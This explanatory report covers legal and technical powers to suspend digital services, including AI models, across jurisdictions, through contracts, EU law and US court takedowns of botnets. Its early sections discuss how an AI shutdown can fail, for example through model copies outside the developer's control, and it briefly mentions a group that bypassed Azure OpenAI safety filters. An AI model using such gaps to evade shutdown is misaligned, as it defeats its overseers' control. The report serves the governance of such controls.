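# Legal authority for emergency suspension of digital services across jurisdictions

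## What does it take to switch off a digital service by law?

Emergency suspension of a digital service means stopping it quickly and reversibly, for one user, one customer or everyone. The service may be an AI model that customers reach over the internet, a cloud account, a server, a domain name or a network. Authority to stop it can come from a contract, a court, sanctions law, export controls, European regulation or a national emergency statute. These sources differ in who may act, on what grounds and how fast, and in how far their authority extends beyond the acting country's borders. In June 2026, for example, the US company Anthropic had to disable two of its Claude models for all customers after a government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

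### The layers of a service

An online service depends on a chain of companies, and it can go down if almost any one of them stops providing its part. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a US law blog, hosting and cloud companies form one layer, which depends on a lower layer of networks, domain names and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). Companies that supply computing, hosting, domain names or network access to others are called infrastructure providers. A social network can delete a single post, but most infrastructure providers cannot fit their response to the size of the problem, according to the advocacy site Protect the Stack.

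The most precise place to switch off a hosted AI model is its own interface, which may be a chat page, an app, or the programming interface through which other companies' software sends it requests. The developer controls this layer and can withdraw one model while its others keep running. A popular model is available through several services, and a complete stop has to cover them all. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four Anthropic services and three outside clouds through which customers reach a single model. A complete stop also has to reach every copy, but closing the developer's interface does not affect copies on machines the developer does not control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists this limit among the ways a shutdown can fail. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has this problem from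 the day of its release.

The next level down is the cloud account. Many companies rent computing from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of owning servers, and the provider can cut off their service through its own control systems. Google Cloud usually suspends a "project", which contains a customer's machines, databases and stored files. Suspension shuts down every workload in the project and blocks its users, so a customer who keeps a payroll database in the same project as an offending program loses access to both.

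The account runs on a physical server in a data centre. The operator of the building can disconnect the server, and police with a warrant can seize it. Either step is certain to stop the server, but it may be serving many people. Early on June 21, 2011, FBI agents raided space in Reston, Virginia, that the Swiss hosting firm DigitalOne leased. DigitalOne said the agents were supposed to take three servers and took many more. *Are You Ready For An FBI Server Takedown?* (Schwartz, 2011) reported that the websites of 120 unrelated companies went offline. One of the companies was Curbed, a network of news sites that was offline for a whole day. *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) gave the likely explanation that each of the firm's racks could hold the data of many clients, most of which were themselves hosts with hundreds or thousands of smaller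 customers.

Domain names involve a different set of companies. A registrar sells the name to its user, the registrant. A registry keeps the master file for everything under an ending such as .org, and that file is what lets a browser turn a name into an IP address. The law journal article *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows* (2025) counts both among the less visible points of control over what people can reach online. Their options appear in Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *DNS Level Action to Address Abuses* (2021), a handbook that came out of talks between governments, companies and civil society groups:

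- A lock stops anyone from transferring, deleting or editing the name, but the site keeps working.
- A hold removes the name from the master file, so that it stops working worldwide. The registry can undo this.
- A redirect sends visitors to another server, for example one that logs the traffic in order to identify victims.
- A transfer moves the name to another registrar for safekeeping.
- Deletion is the extreme step. It is harder to undo than a hold and often less effective, because the old registrant may simply register the name again.

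Of the measures in this list, a hold comes closest to switching a service off worldwide, but the server keeps running, and anyone who knows its IP address can still reach it. A hold can also disable far more than a website, since email, databases and other services may depend on the same domain name, as the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network warns. The handbook therefore reserves action on domain names for serious and deliberate abuse, and directs complaints about content to the site's operator and its hosting company first.

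At the network layer, internet access providers, transit carriers (which move traffic between networks) and exchanges (where networks meet) can cut a host off from the internet altogether. Doing so may also take down hundreds of what the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, calls "innocent bystander" websites. A large data centre is hard to cut off completely. Colgan and colleagues observe that whoever orders the cut must reach many private parties, and that a single missed path leaves the data centre connected.

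DNS blocking is a milder network measure that stops a particular group of users from finding a service. The server that looks up domain names for those users returns a false answer or none. The service stays online for everyone else, as Aaron (2026) stresses in *SAC127*, a presentation of work by the security committee of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. Users can get around the block by switching to another lookup server, and about 21% of users worldwide already rely on public ones. Blocks also hit the wrong targets. A speaker in ICANN's *SSAC Lightning Talks* (2026) cited collateral damage to Google Drive from Italy's anti-piracy system, Piracy Shield.

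Payment is the last layer. Banks and card processors can cut off a service's income without touching its machines, but the service keeps running until its money runs out or its suppliers stop waiting to be paid. The effect is much more direct when the same company provides the computing and bills for it. If Google suspends a customer's billing account over a missed payment or suspected fraud, every resource attached to that account stops, and the customer may have to restart some of them manually after paying.

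### The five parts of a suspension power

A workable power to suspend a service, whether in a contract or a statute, needs five parts. The *trigger* is the set of facts that must exist before anyone may use the power. The *decision-maker* judges whether those facts exist. The *addressee* is the person or company ordered to act. The *action ordered* specifies what must stop, for whom and for how long. *Review* allows the affected party to challenge the decision, before or after the stop. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's handbook uses a similar sequence of identification, evaluation, action and recourse. It has less need for a separate addressee because a registrar that applies its own policy both makes the decision and carries it out.

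Suspending a simple cloud account has the same structure. Suppose a small firm runs a customer-service chatbot in a Google Cloud project, and someone starts using the project to host fake login pages. The trigger is a breach of Google's terms of service or acceptable use policy. The firm must fix the breach at once, or Google may suspend the project. Google is both the decision-maker and, in effect, the addressee, so no one has to send an order. The action is to stop all the project's workloads, including the chatbot. For review, the firm removes the offending pages and appeals through its Google Cloud console to Google, which made the original decision.

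The suspension can be reversed only for a limited time. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and fully deletes it about 30 days later, though some stored data is deleted much sooner. If Google had disabled only one employee's account instead of suspending the project, the chatbot would have kept running as long as the project had another active owner.

The addressee is the easiest of the five parts to get wrong. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system. The developer would be easy to find but unable to carry out a suspension order.

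### Permission, compulsion and demands for data

Google's power over the chatbot is a contractual right, so Google is free not to use it. In January 2021 Amazon used such a right to take Parler, a social network, offline after warning it of 98 posts that Amazon said encouraged violence. No official had ordered the cutoff, and under the same contract Amazon could have kept Parler online. On New Hampshire Public Radio (2021), Evelyn Douek, a Harvard scholar of online speech, questioned whether web hosts should make such decisions, given how hard it is to hold them to account.

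A state's power to compel a provider matters when the provider will not act voluntarily or wants the protection of an order first. Compulsion usually involves a formal decision-maker and a route of appeal, and it takes longer than voluntary action. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities would realistically have to go to court if companies refused to stop a dangerous AI system. Some scholars would narrow the gap between permitting providers to act and compelling them to by giving them standing duties. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that companies supplying large-scale computing should keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break AI rules.

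Many powers that seem relevant to an emergency only let authorities obtain information. A warrant for a customer's emails normally leaves the service running, because the provider can copy the emails and hand them over. Seizing the hardware, however, can stop the service. EFF described a search warrant the FBI used while investigating bomb threats, which covered the emails, files and connection records on a server in a data-centre facility shared by two groups, May First and Riseup. The server kept no logs, so seizing it yielded nothing useful, and the threats continued. Although the warrant was meant to collect evidence, it cut off the people who relied on the server. An authority that openly wants to stop a service needs a power that provides for it. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network accordingly runs separate programmes on cross-border access to evidence and on cross-border action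 against domain names.

### Making law about conduct abroad and enforcing it there

A digital service's customers, servers and headquarters are often in different countries, and international law treats making a rule differently from enforcing it. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for US judges, distinguishes jurisdiction to prescribe (make law for certain people or conduct), to adjudicate (decide cases in court) and to enforce (compel compliance or punish noncompliance).

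Under the Restatement (Fourth), a summary of US foreign relations law excerpted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a state has jurisdiction to prescribe, or make law, for persons, property and conduct in its territory, and for conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect there. A country may therefore forbid a foreign company from offering its residents a dangerous service.

A state can normally enforce its laws only within its own borders. The Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises the US Congress, notes that criminal investigations in another country require the acquiescence or consent of its authorities, and preferably their help. US officials, for example, cannot lawfully send agents to unplug a server in Frankfurt unless Germany agrees.

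States get around this limit by finding equipment, companies or people within their jurisdiction. DigitalOne was a Swiss company, but the FBI could act because its servers were in Virginia. An order to a domestic registry is even more effective, since it can disable a domain name everywhere. A state with no such target can still block access from its own territory, which Aaron gives as one reason governments use DNS blocking. Italian law goes further. The speaker at the ICANN session said that Piracy Shield's filtering duties apply to VPN and DNS providers wherever they are, though whether a provider with no staff or assets in Italy will comply depends on enforcement.

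### Why speed has several clocks

Shutting down a digital service involves five consecutive intervals, and different people control them. An official who promises to do it "within hours" may be counting from any of several moments.

*Detection* runs from the start of the problem until somebody notices it, and can be the longest of the five. In 2026 a review of Anthropic's security tests found three incidents of unauthorised access dating back as far as April, according to the office of US Representative Lieu.

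*Decision* is the time needed to determine that the trigger has been met. For the chatbot account, one employee could make this judgment, while a court needs an application and evidence. Colgan and colleagues fear that when several bodies share responsibility, they will not agree soon enough that a system has crossed the threshold. A duty to warn the affected party adds to this time. When a domain registry passes on a complaint without a court order, it commonly gives the registrar a limited period, such as 48 hours, to resolve it with the registrant. For phishing, malware and court orders, notice can come after the cutoff.

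*Service* means delivering the order to a person or organisation that can carry it out. It takes no time when Google acts on its own decision. It may take a long time if a data centre operator does not answer the phone, or if the order must go to a dozen network companies.

*Technical execution* often takes time. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a change to a customer's access policy typically takes two minutes to spread through its systems and may take seven or longer. Removing someone from a group that holds the permission can take hours to take effect, and in the meantime the old permission may still work. Programs often hold temporary credentials, which are short-lived keys to an account. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, these last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that customers must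 also change the permissions of the user or role behind stolen credentials to stop their misuse.

*Confirmation* is the time it takes to establish that the service has stopped. After the June 2026 order, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent one of the two models a greeting about once a minute. It got its first refusal at 9:59 pm Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the company received the order. The script tested only one account through one access route, and an authority would have to check the others too. The check must also suit the layer at which the service is blocked. After a registry puts a domain name on hold, a lookup of the name will fail, but anyone who has the IP address can still reach the server.

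## When may a provider cut off a customer on its own authority?

Contract is usually the fastest legal tool for stopping a digital service. The standard terms of large cloud companies and AI developers let them suspend service, and customers accept those terms when they open an account. No judge or official has to approve a particular cutoff. Termination, which ends the contract for good, often requires 30 days' notice, so the right to suspend matters more in an emergency.

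### What the contracts allow

Amazon Web Services has one of the broadest suspension clauses. Under its customer agreement, AWS (2026) may suspend all or part of a customer's access "immediately upon notice", so it can cut off access as soon as it notifies the customer. The grounds include a security risk to AWS or any third party, possible harm to other customers' systems, possible legal liability, fraud, material breach and non-payment. AWS need only "reasonably determine" that one of these applies. Customers are responsible for nearly everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, so a program that acts against its owner's wishes gives AWS the same grounds for suspension as deliberate misuse.

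Microsoft accepts tighter limits in its Online Subscription Agreement, whose posted text dates from March 2019. It may suspend a paying customer to prevent unauthorised access to data, or because the customer has broken the agreement's terms, failed to pay, or ignored a claim of infringement. It must suspend only the minimum necessary part of the service, and only for as long as the problem lasts. Microsoft gives notice first unless it reasonably believes it must act at once.

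Google may suspend a Google Cloud customer who has not resolved a breach of its use policy within 24 hours, according to *Google Cloud Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. If the breach creates an emergency security issue, Google may suspend the project without warning. In September 2026 ConductAtlas recorded two changes to the terms. Google may now suspend customers who pay by bank transfer or another delayed method if it reasonably judges that they might not pay, and it may terminate immediately for a breach that the customer cannot cure.

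AI developers use similar clauses but add some grounds for suspension. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend service when its services are at risk or under attack, when a customer breaks the usage policy, when the law prohibits the service, or when providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic may also suspend customers if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. A cloud company's decision to cut off one developer can therefore interrupt service to thousands of businesses, as their contracts allow.

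OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 defined a "Security Emergency" as any customer use that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement or liability, including to outsiders. If one of a customer's own users caused the problem, OpenAI could first ask the customer to suspend that user, and act itself if the customer was slow. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI's consumer terms of March 2026, which ConductAtlas quotes, allow suspension if use of the service could harm "OpenAI, our users, or anyone else".

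| Provider | Main grounds for suspension | Notice | Stored data | Liability to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk to anyone, possible harm to other customers, possible liability, fraud, breach, non-payment | With the suspension | Kept for 30 days after an ordinary termination; no such promise after termination for cause | None for unavailability; total capped at 12 months' fees |
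| Microsoft | Risk of unauthorised access to data, breach, non-payment, ignored infringement claim | Before, unless urgent; 30 days for non-payment | May be deleted if the problem persists 60 days after suspension | Direct damages only, up to 12 months' fees |
| Google Cloud | Policy breach unresolved after 24 hours, security emergency, risk of non-payment | Email warning; none in a security emergency | Users lose access to the suspended project | Disclaims all warranties |
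| Anthropic | Risk to its services, breach, legal prohibition, higher costs, cutoff by a supplier | Reasonable efforts to notify | No liability for data lost through suspension | None for suspension; otherwise capped at 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Legal requirement, breach, "Security Emergency" | Reasonable efforts to notify first, where time allows | Deleted within 30 days of termination | Capped at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

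The liability limits mean that a mistaken suspension costs the provider little. If the small firm with the customer-service chatbot pays its cloud company $1,000 a month and loses $200,000 in sales during a wrongful cutoff, a cap of 12 months' fees would let it recover at most $12,000. It would probably recover much less, because these contracts also exclude lost profits. AWS can also keep charging the customer fees during a suspension.

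A customer suspended by mistake can have trouble regaining access. Google has repeatedly suspended SSLMate, a company that manages website security certificates. After one suspension, its founder, Andrew Ayer, appealed, and two days later he received an automated email confirming that SSLMate had lost all access. CIO Influence reported that Google restored the account after he described the episode on social media. One customer's connection kept working through every suspension, although it used the same suspended project as the others, so suspending an account evidently does not always stop everything in it.

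A customer who wants a neutral decision may have to wait weeks to start the process. Anthropic's terms set aside 45 days for informal talks before arbitration, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement set aside 60. Anthropic's terms let either side ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime. OpenAI's exception for court orders covered only misuse of the service or infringement, which would not help a customer trying to regain access.

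These clauses are mainly about customers who misbehave, and they fit less well when the developer's own model is the danger and its customers have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's suspension clause covers risks *to* its services but does not plainly cover a risk *from* them to outsiders, unless a customer has also broken the rules or the law forbids the service. Anthropic can end a contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice. AWS addresses the problem more directly. It normally promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important function, but may skip this to address an emergency or comply with the law. The cap on damages would still protect a developer that withdrew a dangerous model without a clear contractual ground, so the gap is probably more of a legal concern than a cause of delay in a shutdown.

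### Protection from lawsuits in the United States

In US law, a provider's first defence is its contract with the customer. After Amazon took the social network Parler offline in January 2021, Parler sued to get its hosting back, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. A federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service because another clause let Amazon suspend or terminate immediately when a customer was in breach. The current AWS agreement also has a 30-day cure period for ordinary termination and a right to suspend immediately.

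The defence has limits. Contracts in most US states carry an implied duty of good faith, which restrains a party that uses its discretion dishonestly or to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. Under California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, a party also cannot enforce a term that excuses it from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. A provider that invented a security risk to ruin a competitor could not rely on its liability cap.

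Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996, also protects providers of online services from liability for voluntary, good-faith action to restrict access to material that they themselves consider obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". This protection applies even if the Constitution would protect the material from government censorship. The material can include software. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied a neighbouring clause to protect a security company that had blocked another firm's advertising program. The same court narrowed the protection in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), holding that it does not cover a company that blocks a rival's product for competitive reasons.

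It is unclear how far section 230(c)(2) would protect a provider in an AI emergency. Blocking a program that spreads malware resembles what the appeals court protected in *Zango*. Cutting off a customer's entire computing account because an AI agent might misuse it is less clearly a restriction on access to "material", the term the statute uses. The provider would probably rely first on its contract and then on the statute, which would be most useful against people with whom it has no contract.

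Officials sometimes prefer to ask a provider to cut off a customer rather than order it to. AWS may terminate a customer immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so an agency with no power to order a cutoff can still obtain one if Amazon agrees. The U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), ruling that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech that the government dislikes.

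### Reasons and complaints in Europe

European law lets providers suspend customers quickly but requires them to explain why. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, covers hosting services, which store information at a customer's request and include cloud storage and web hosting. If a host suspends an account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms, article 17 entitles the customer to a clear and specific *statement of reasons*. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The host must provide it by the date the restriction takes effect, so the duty does not require the host to delay the suspension.

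The right to complain covers fewer services. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone. Platforms are hosts that also make their users' information public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A company that only rents out servers is normally not a platform, and the law exempts most small firms. The firm with the chatbot could therefore demand reasons from its cloud host but might have no statutory right to an internal appeal. The duty to give reasons also depends on the ground for the suspension, because article 17 concerns the customer's information and does not mention unpaid bills. A hosted AI model is a harder case because it generates answers rather than only storing what customers upload.

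A second law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, protects businesses that reach consumers through an intermediary such as an app store or marketplace. It treats suspension and termination differently:

- For a *suspension*, the intermediary must give its reasons before or at the moment the suspension takes effect.
- For a *termination* of the whole service, it must give its reasons at least 30 days in advance.

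The 30 days do not apply if a legal duty requires faster action, if national law gives the intermediary an overriding reason to terminate, or if the business has repeatedly broken the terms. An app store could therefore remove a dangerous AI app within minutes if it sent its reasons at the same time. In all cases, the business may use the intermediary's complaint process, and the intermediary must reinstate it without undue delay if the decision proves wrong. The Regulation does not normally cover a cloud company that only supplies computing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the Regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

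### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft invoked its terms of service against Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, which had reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store phone calls intercepted in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises press reports that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Microsoft had already carried out one internal review, and in May it announced that, based on what it knew then, it had kept its human rights commitments.

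The allegation became public on August 6, when the *Guardian* published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. On August 15 Microsoft announced a new review and said its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services. That was 50 days after the article and 41 days after the review began.

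Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers prevented it from looking at the stored calls, so the reviewers worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain itself.

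Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, and said that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Amnesty International noted that it also kept supplying other products to the defence ministry. The data that the cutoff mainly targeted may already have been moved by then. *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) quotes the *Guardian*'s report that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the cutoff did no operational damage.

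Detection took about three years and the decision took seven weeks, while the technical step seems to have caused no delay. The publicity that prompted the review also alerted the customer, who then had ample time to move the data. Microsoft could have acted sooner by suspending the subscriptions on suspicion and investigating afterwards, since its standard terms allow immediate suspension when it reasonably believes this is necessary. But it would then have cut off a national military because of a newspaper article it had not yet checked.

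### Could contract make public powers unnecessary?

There is a good case for leaving emergency cutoffs to providers. They control the machines, they can act on a reasonable belief, and their liability to customers is small. Contracts also apply across borders more easily than government orders do. Microsoft, a US company, withdrew services that an Israeli customer was using in the Netherlands, and it needed no approval from a court or official in any of the three countries.

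But providers do not have to use these rights, and people harmed by a customer usually cannot enforce the contract because they are not parties to it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights. The contract gives nobody a way to overrule a provider that decides to keep a dangerous customer online.

A provider also has authority over only its own customers. If Unit 8200 did move its files to Amazon, Microsoft's terms would no longer apply to them. OpenAI's agreement allowed it to share information about a suspended customer's abusive content where reasonably necessary to protect others, but did not require it to warn the customer's next provider. Suspending an AI system that runs on several clouds would require a separate decision by each company, and a system on its owner's machines might have no provider able to suspend it.

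Providers also have a financial reason not to cut off customers, although contracts can reduce the loss. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer terminated for breach immediately owed the rest of any minimum spending it had promised. The larger loss is future business from that customer and others like it. Berger describes Israel as a key market for US technology companies and warns that security agencies may stop relying on private providers if such cutoffs become common. The financial conflict is greatest when a developer must decide whether to withdraw its most profitable model.

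Cloud companies have particular trouble proving misuse. AWS, like Microsoft, promises not to look at customers' content except for limited purposes such as maintaining the service or complying with the law. It may notice unusual traffic or a sudden rise in computing use without knowing what the customer is doing. AI developers can often see more. OpenAI's agreement let it use customers' prompts and the model's answers to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. A developer may therefore spot misuse of its hosted model before the company that supplies the servers does.

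Defenders of the contractual approach can reply that reputation and liability already push providers to act. Microsoft's case supports them on reputation. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* recounts protests by employees and activists against the use of Microsoft's cloud for surveillance of Palestinians, and the company gave up part of a government contract without an order. Liability can have the same effect, since AWS lists possible liability to third parties as a ground for immediate suspension, and under the DSA a host that knows of illegal content can lose its legal protection unless it acts quickly.

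Both pressures depend on someone finding out. Microsoft's first review led to no announced cutoff, and the second began only after journalists published their sources' accounts. Lawsuits come even later, usually after the harm is done. The provider's incentive to act is strongest when an attack threatens its own systems, because it then has the evidence and bears the damage. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on third parties and the customer is valuable.

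Pressure can also make a provider act too quickly. Critics said this of Microsoft when it briefly suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under EU sanctions, in July 2025. Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions, but cautions that its involvement could lead to hasty restrictions on private companies.

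## How do courts get infrastructure seized or disabled within days?

When a provider will not use its contractual rights, a US federal court can order it to disable a service, often within a day or two of the request and before the service's operators know about the case. The procedure developed in lawsuits over malware. Microsoft has filed around 40 cases against cybercriminals since 2008, according to its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026). Google applied for the same kind of order in *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which concerned a network of over ten million infected devices.

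### How a civil takedown works

Most of these cases target a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The infected computers take instructions from command-and-control servers, which they often find by domain name. Whoever takes over those domain names can cut the criminals off from thousands of infected computers at once without accessing the computers themselves.

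The case documents in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) show the sequence. On June 10, 2026, Microsoft sued five unidentified "John Does" in the federal court in Miami over Amadey, a program that gives attackers access to a computer, and StealC, which steals passwords. It asked the court to seal the case so that the defendants would not see the complaint, and to let it notify them electronically later. The court agreed the next day and issued a temporary restraining order, which forbids or requires certain acts until the judge can hold a hearing.

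This was an ex parte order, which the court issued without hearing from the party it affects. Rule 65(b), as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, sets two conditions for such an order. Sworn facts must clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can respond. The applicant's lawyer must also describe in writing any efforts to notify the other side and explain why the court should not require notice.

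Acting without notice is easy to justify against a botnet because a defendant who is warned can move it and destroy evidence, as ICANN's slide presentation on online crime, *DNS Abuse*, points out. In a 2021 case about domain names that imitated Microsoft's by swapping similar letters, Judge Rossie Alston Jr. made the necessary findings that Microsoft was likely to win, that irreparable harm would follow without an order, and that there was good cause to act without notice. JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) quotes these findings.

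The defendants are unlikely to obey, so the order has to reach the companies that keep their service online. Under Rule 65(d), an order binds the parties, their agents and anyone who actively cooperates with them, once they have actual notice of it. A registry that unknowingly lists a criminal's domain name does not clearly belong to any of these groups. Microsoft and Google therefore also rely on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court held that such orders can require help from a company that has done nothing wrong.

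Microsoft then delivers the order to registries, registrars and hosts. In the Amadey-StealC case, it sought an injunction requiring registries and registrars to transfer the listed domain names to Microsoft or disable them, block further changes without a court order, and preserve the associated content. An order may give these companies some time to comply. In a 2020 case about pandemic-themed phishing emails, Microsoft filed its complaint on June 30 and the judge issued the order on July 1, but gave US registries five business days to act, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*.

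Microsoft usually redirects seized domain names to a *sinkhole*, one of its own servers that logs messages from infected computers and sends no harmful instructions back.

The first order expires after 14 days at most, although the court may extend it for a similar period if there is good cause. The court must hold a hearing as early as possible on a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. A defendant who appears sooner can ask the court to cancel the order on two days' notice. A private applicant must also provide security, in an amount set by the court, to compensate anyone wrongly restrained.

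In the Amadey-StealC case, Microsoft published the papers on June 24, which served as formal notice and gave the defendants 21 days to answer. The court issued a modified restraining order on June 25, 14 days after the first, and a preliminary injunction on July 7. Criminals have little reason to appear and identify themselves. If no defendant answers, the court can decide the case for the plaintiff by default judgment, and no opponent ever tests the plaintiff's evidence.

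### Which wrongs justify an order

An applicant needs a recognised legal wrong as well as an urgent problem. The usual ground is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which also lets victims sue. Microsoft normally adds a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. In its judgment against the Necurs botnet, the court treated the infected version of Windows as a counterfeit product because Necurs had altered it so deeply that it no longer worked normally, yet it still carried Microsoft's marks, according to Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*. The trademark claim gives Microsoft an injury of its own even though the infected computers belong to other people.

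The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), issued in the phishing case, lists both statutes alongside older common-law claims such as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's belongings). More recently, Microsoft has relied on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against organised crime. Different criminals developed Amadey and StealC, but the two programs used the same infrastructure. Microsoft used RICO to present them as a single conspiracy and disrupted more than 200 command-and-control servers through one case.

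These laws help a company when criminals have attacked its products or customers. They help less when an applicant fears a dangerous service that has not broken into any computer, infringed any trademark or otherwise violated the applicant's rights. The court can proceed without the defendants' names, but it must know which domain names or servers to act against. Rule 65(d) requires the court to describe in reasonable detail what must be done, so an order to stop "the botnet" wherever it may be would be too vague for a registry to carry out.

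### From Waledac to Lumma

Microsoft first used this approach against Waledac, a botnet that it believed could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day. On February 22, 2010, a federal judge in Virginia ordered the disconnection of 277 domain names. Cranton, a Microsoft lawyer, called the action the first of its kind and said the company had cut off the vast majority of the infected computers within three days.

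Besides using the domain names, Waledac's computers could pass instructions directly to one another. Microsoft and outside researchers disrupted those connections by technical means, but the malware remained on the infected computers, and their owners had to remove it. The default order that gave Microsoft possession of the domain names came on October 27, eight months after the emergency order.

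The 2025 case against Lumma Stealer was much larger. Lumma's developers rented the program by subscription to other criminals, who used it to steal passwords and financial details. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports that the company found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers between March 16 and May 16. Microsoft sued in Atlanta on May 13 and obtained an order covering about 2,300 domain names. It arranged to redirect more than 1,300 names to its sinkholes, including 300 that police had acted on with Europol's support.

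The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How a global malware operation was taken down from a federal court* (2025) explains that Microsoft chose Atlanta because the region had many victims, including the travel site Booking.com, whose name the criminals had used in fake emails. The ten defendants were unidentified, although Microsoft knew the main developer's alias and believed he was in Russia. The order was mainly useful against infrastructure held by third parties. It required those that owned or operated the suspected domains to give Microsoft control of them, according to *The Lumma Seizure*, an account by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

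### The Storm-2139 case and hosted AI models

Microsoft has also used the procedure to protect a hosted AI service. A group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' API keys (secret codes that let software log in to a service) from public websites. The group used the keys to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed its safety filters and resold access. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

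ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reported that Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. Microsoft filed its complaint on December 19. By January 10, 2025, a judge had authorised it to seize a website central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

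The defendants' locations did not prevent the seizure. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had authority because the group used .org and .net names, whose registries are both in Reston, Virginia, and routed its generated images through an Amazon server in the state. Every .org or .net site depends on those registries, so this argument could bring many foreign services before a Virginia judge.

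The order left the AI model running for legitimate customers. Microsoft operated the service and could reject stolen keys itself, but it needed a court order to take over a website it did not control. The complaint alleged that some of the group's tools also reached other companies' AI services, so cancelling keys at Microsoft alone would not have ended the scheme. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes group members blaming one another after the seizure and publishing personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. This suggests the case unsettled them but does not show how much of the misuse stopped.

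### One day in court, months of preparation

The judge's decision takes up little of the total time. The following table separates it from the work that came before.

| Case | Known preparation | Complaint | First order | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | Months of investigation | By February 22, 2010 | February 22, 2010 | 277 domain names |
| Pandemic phishing | Microsoft had blocked the same group in 2019 | June 30, 2020 | July 1, 2020 | Domain names used for phishing |
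| Storm-2139 | Almost five months after discovery | December 19, 2024 | By January 10, 2025 | A website |
| Lumma Stealer | Infection counts from March 16 | May 13, 2025 | The same week | About 2,300 domain names |
| Amadey-StealC | Infection counts from early May | June 10, 2026 | June 11, 2026 | Over 200 control servers |

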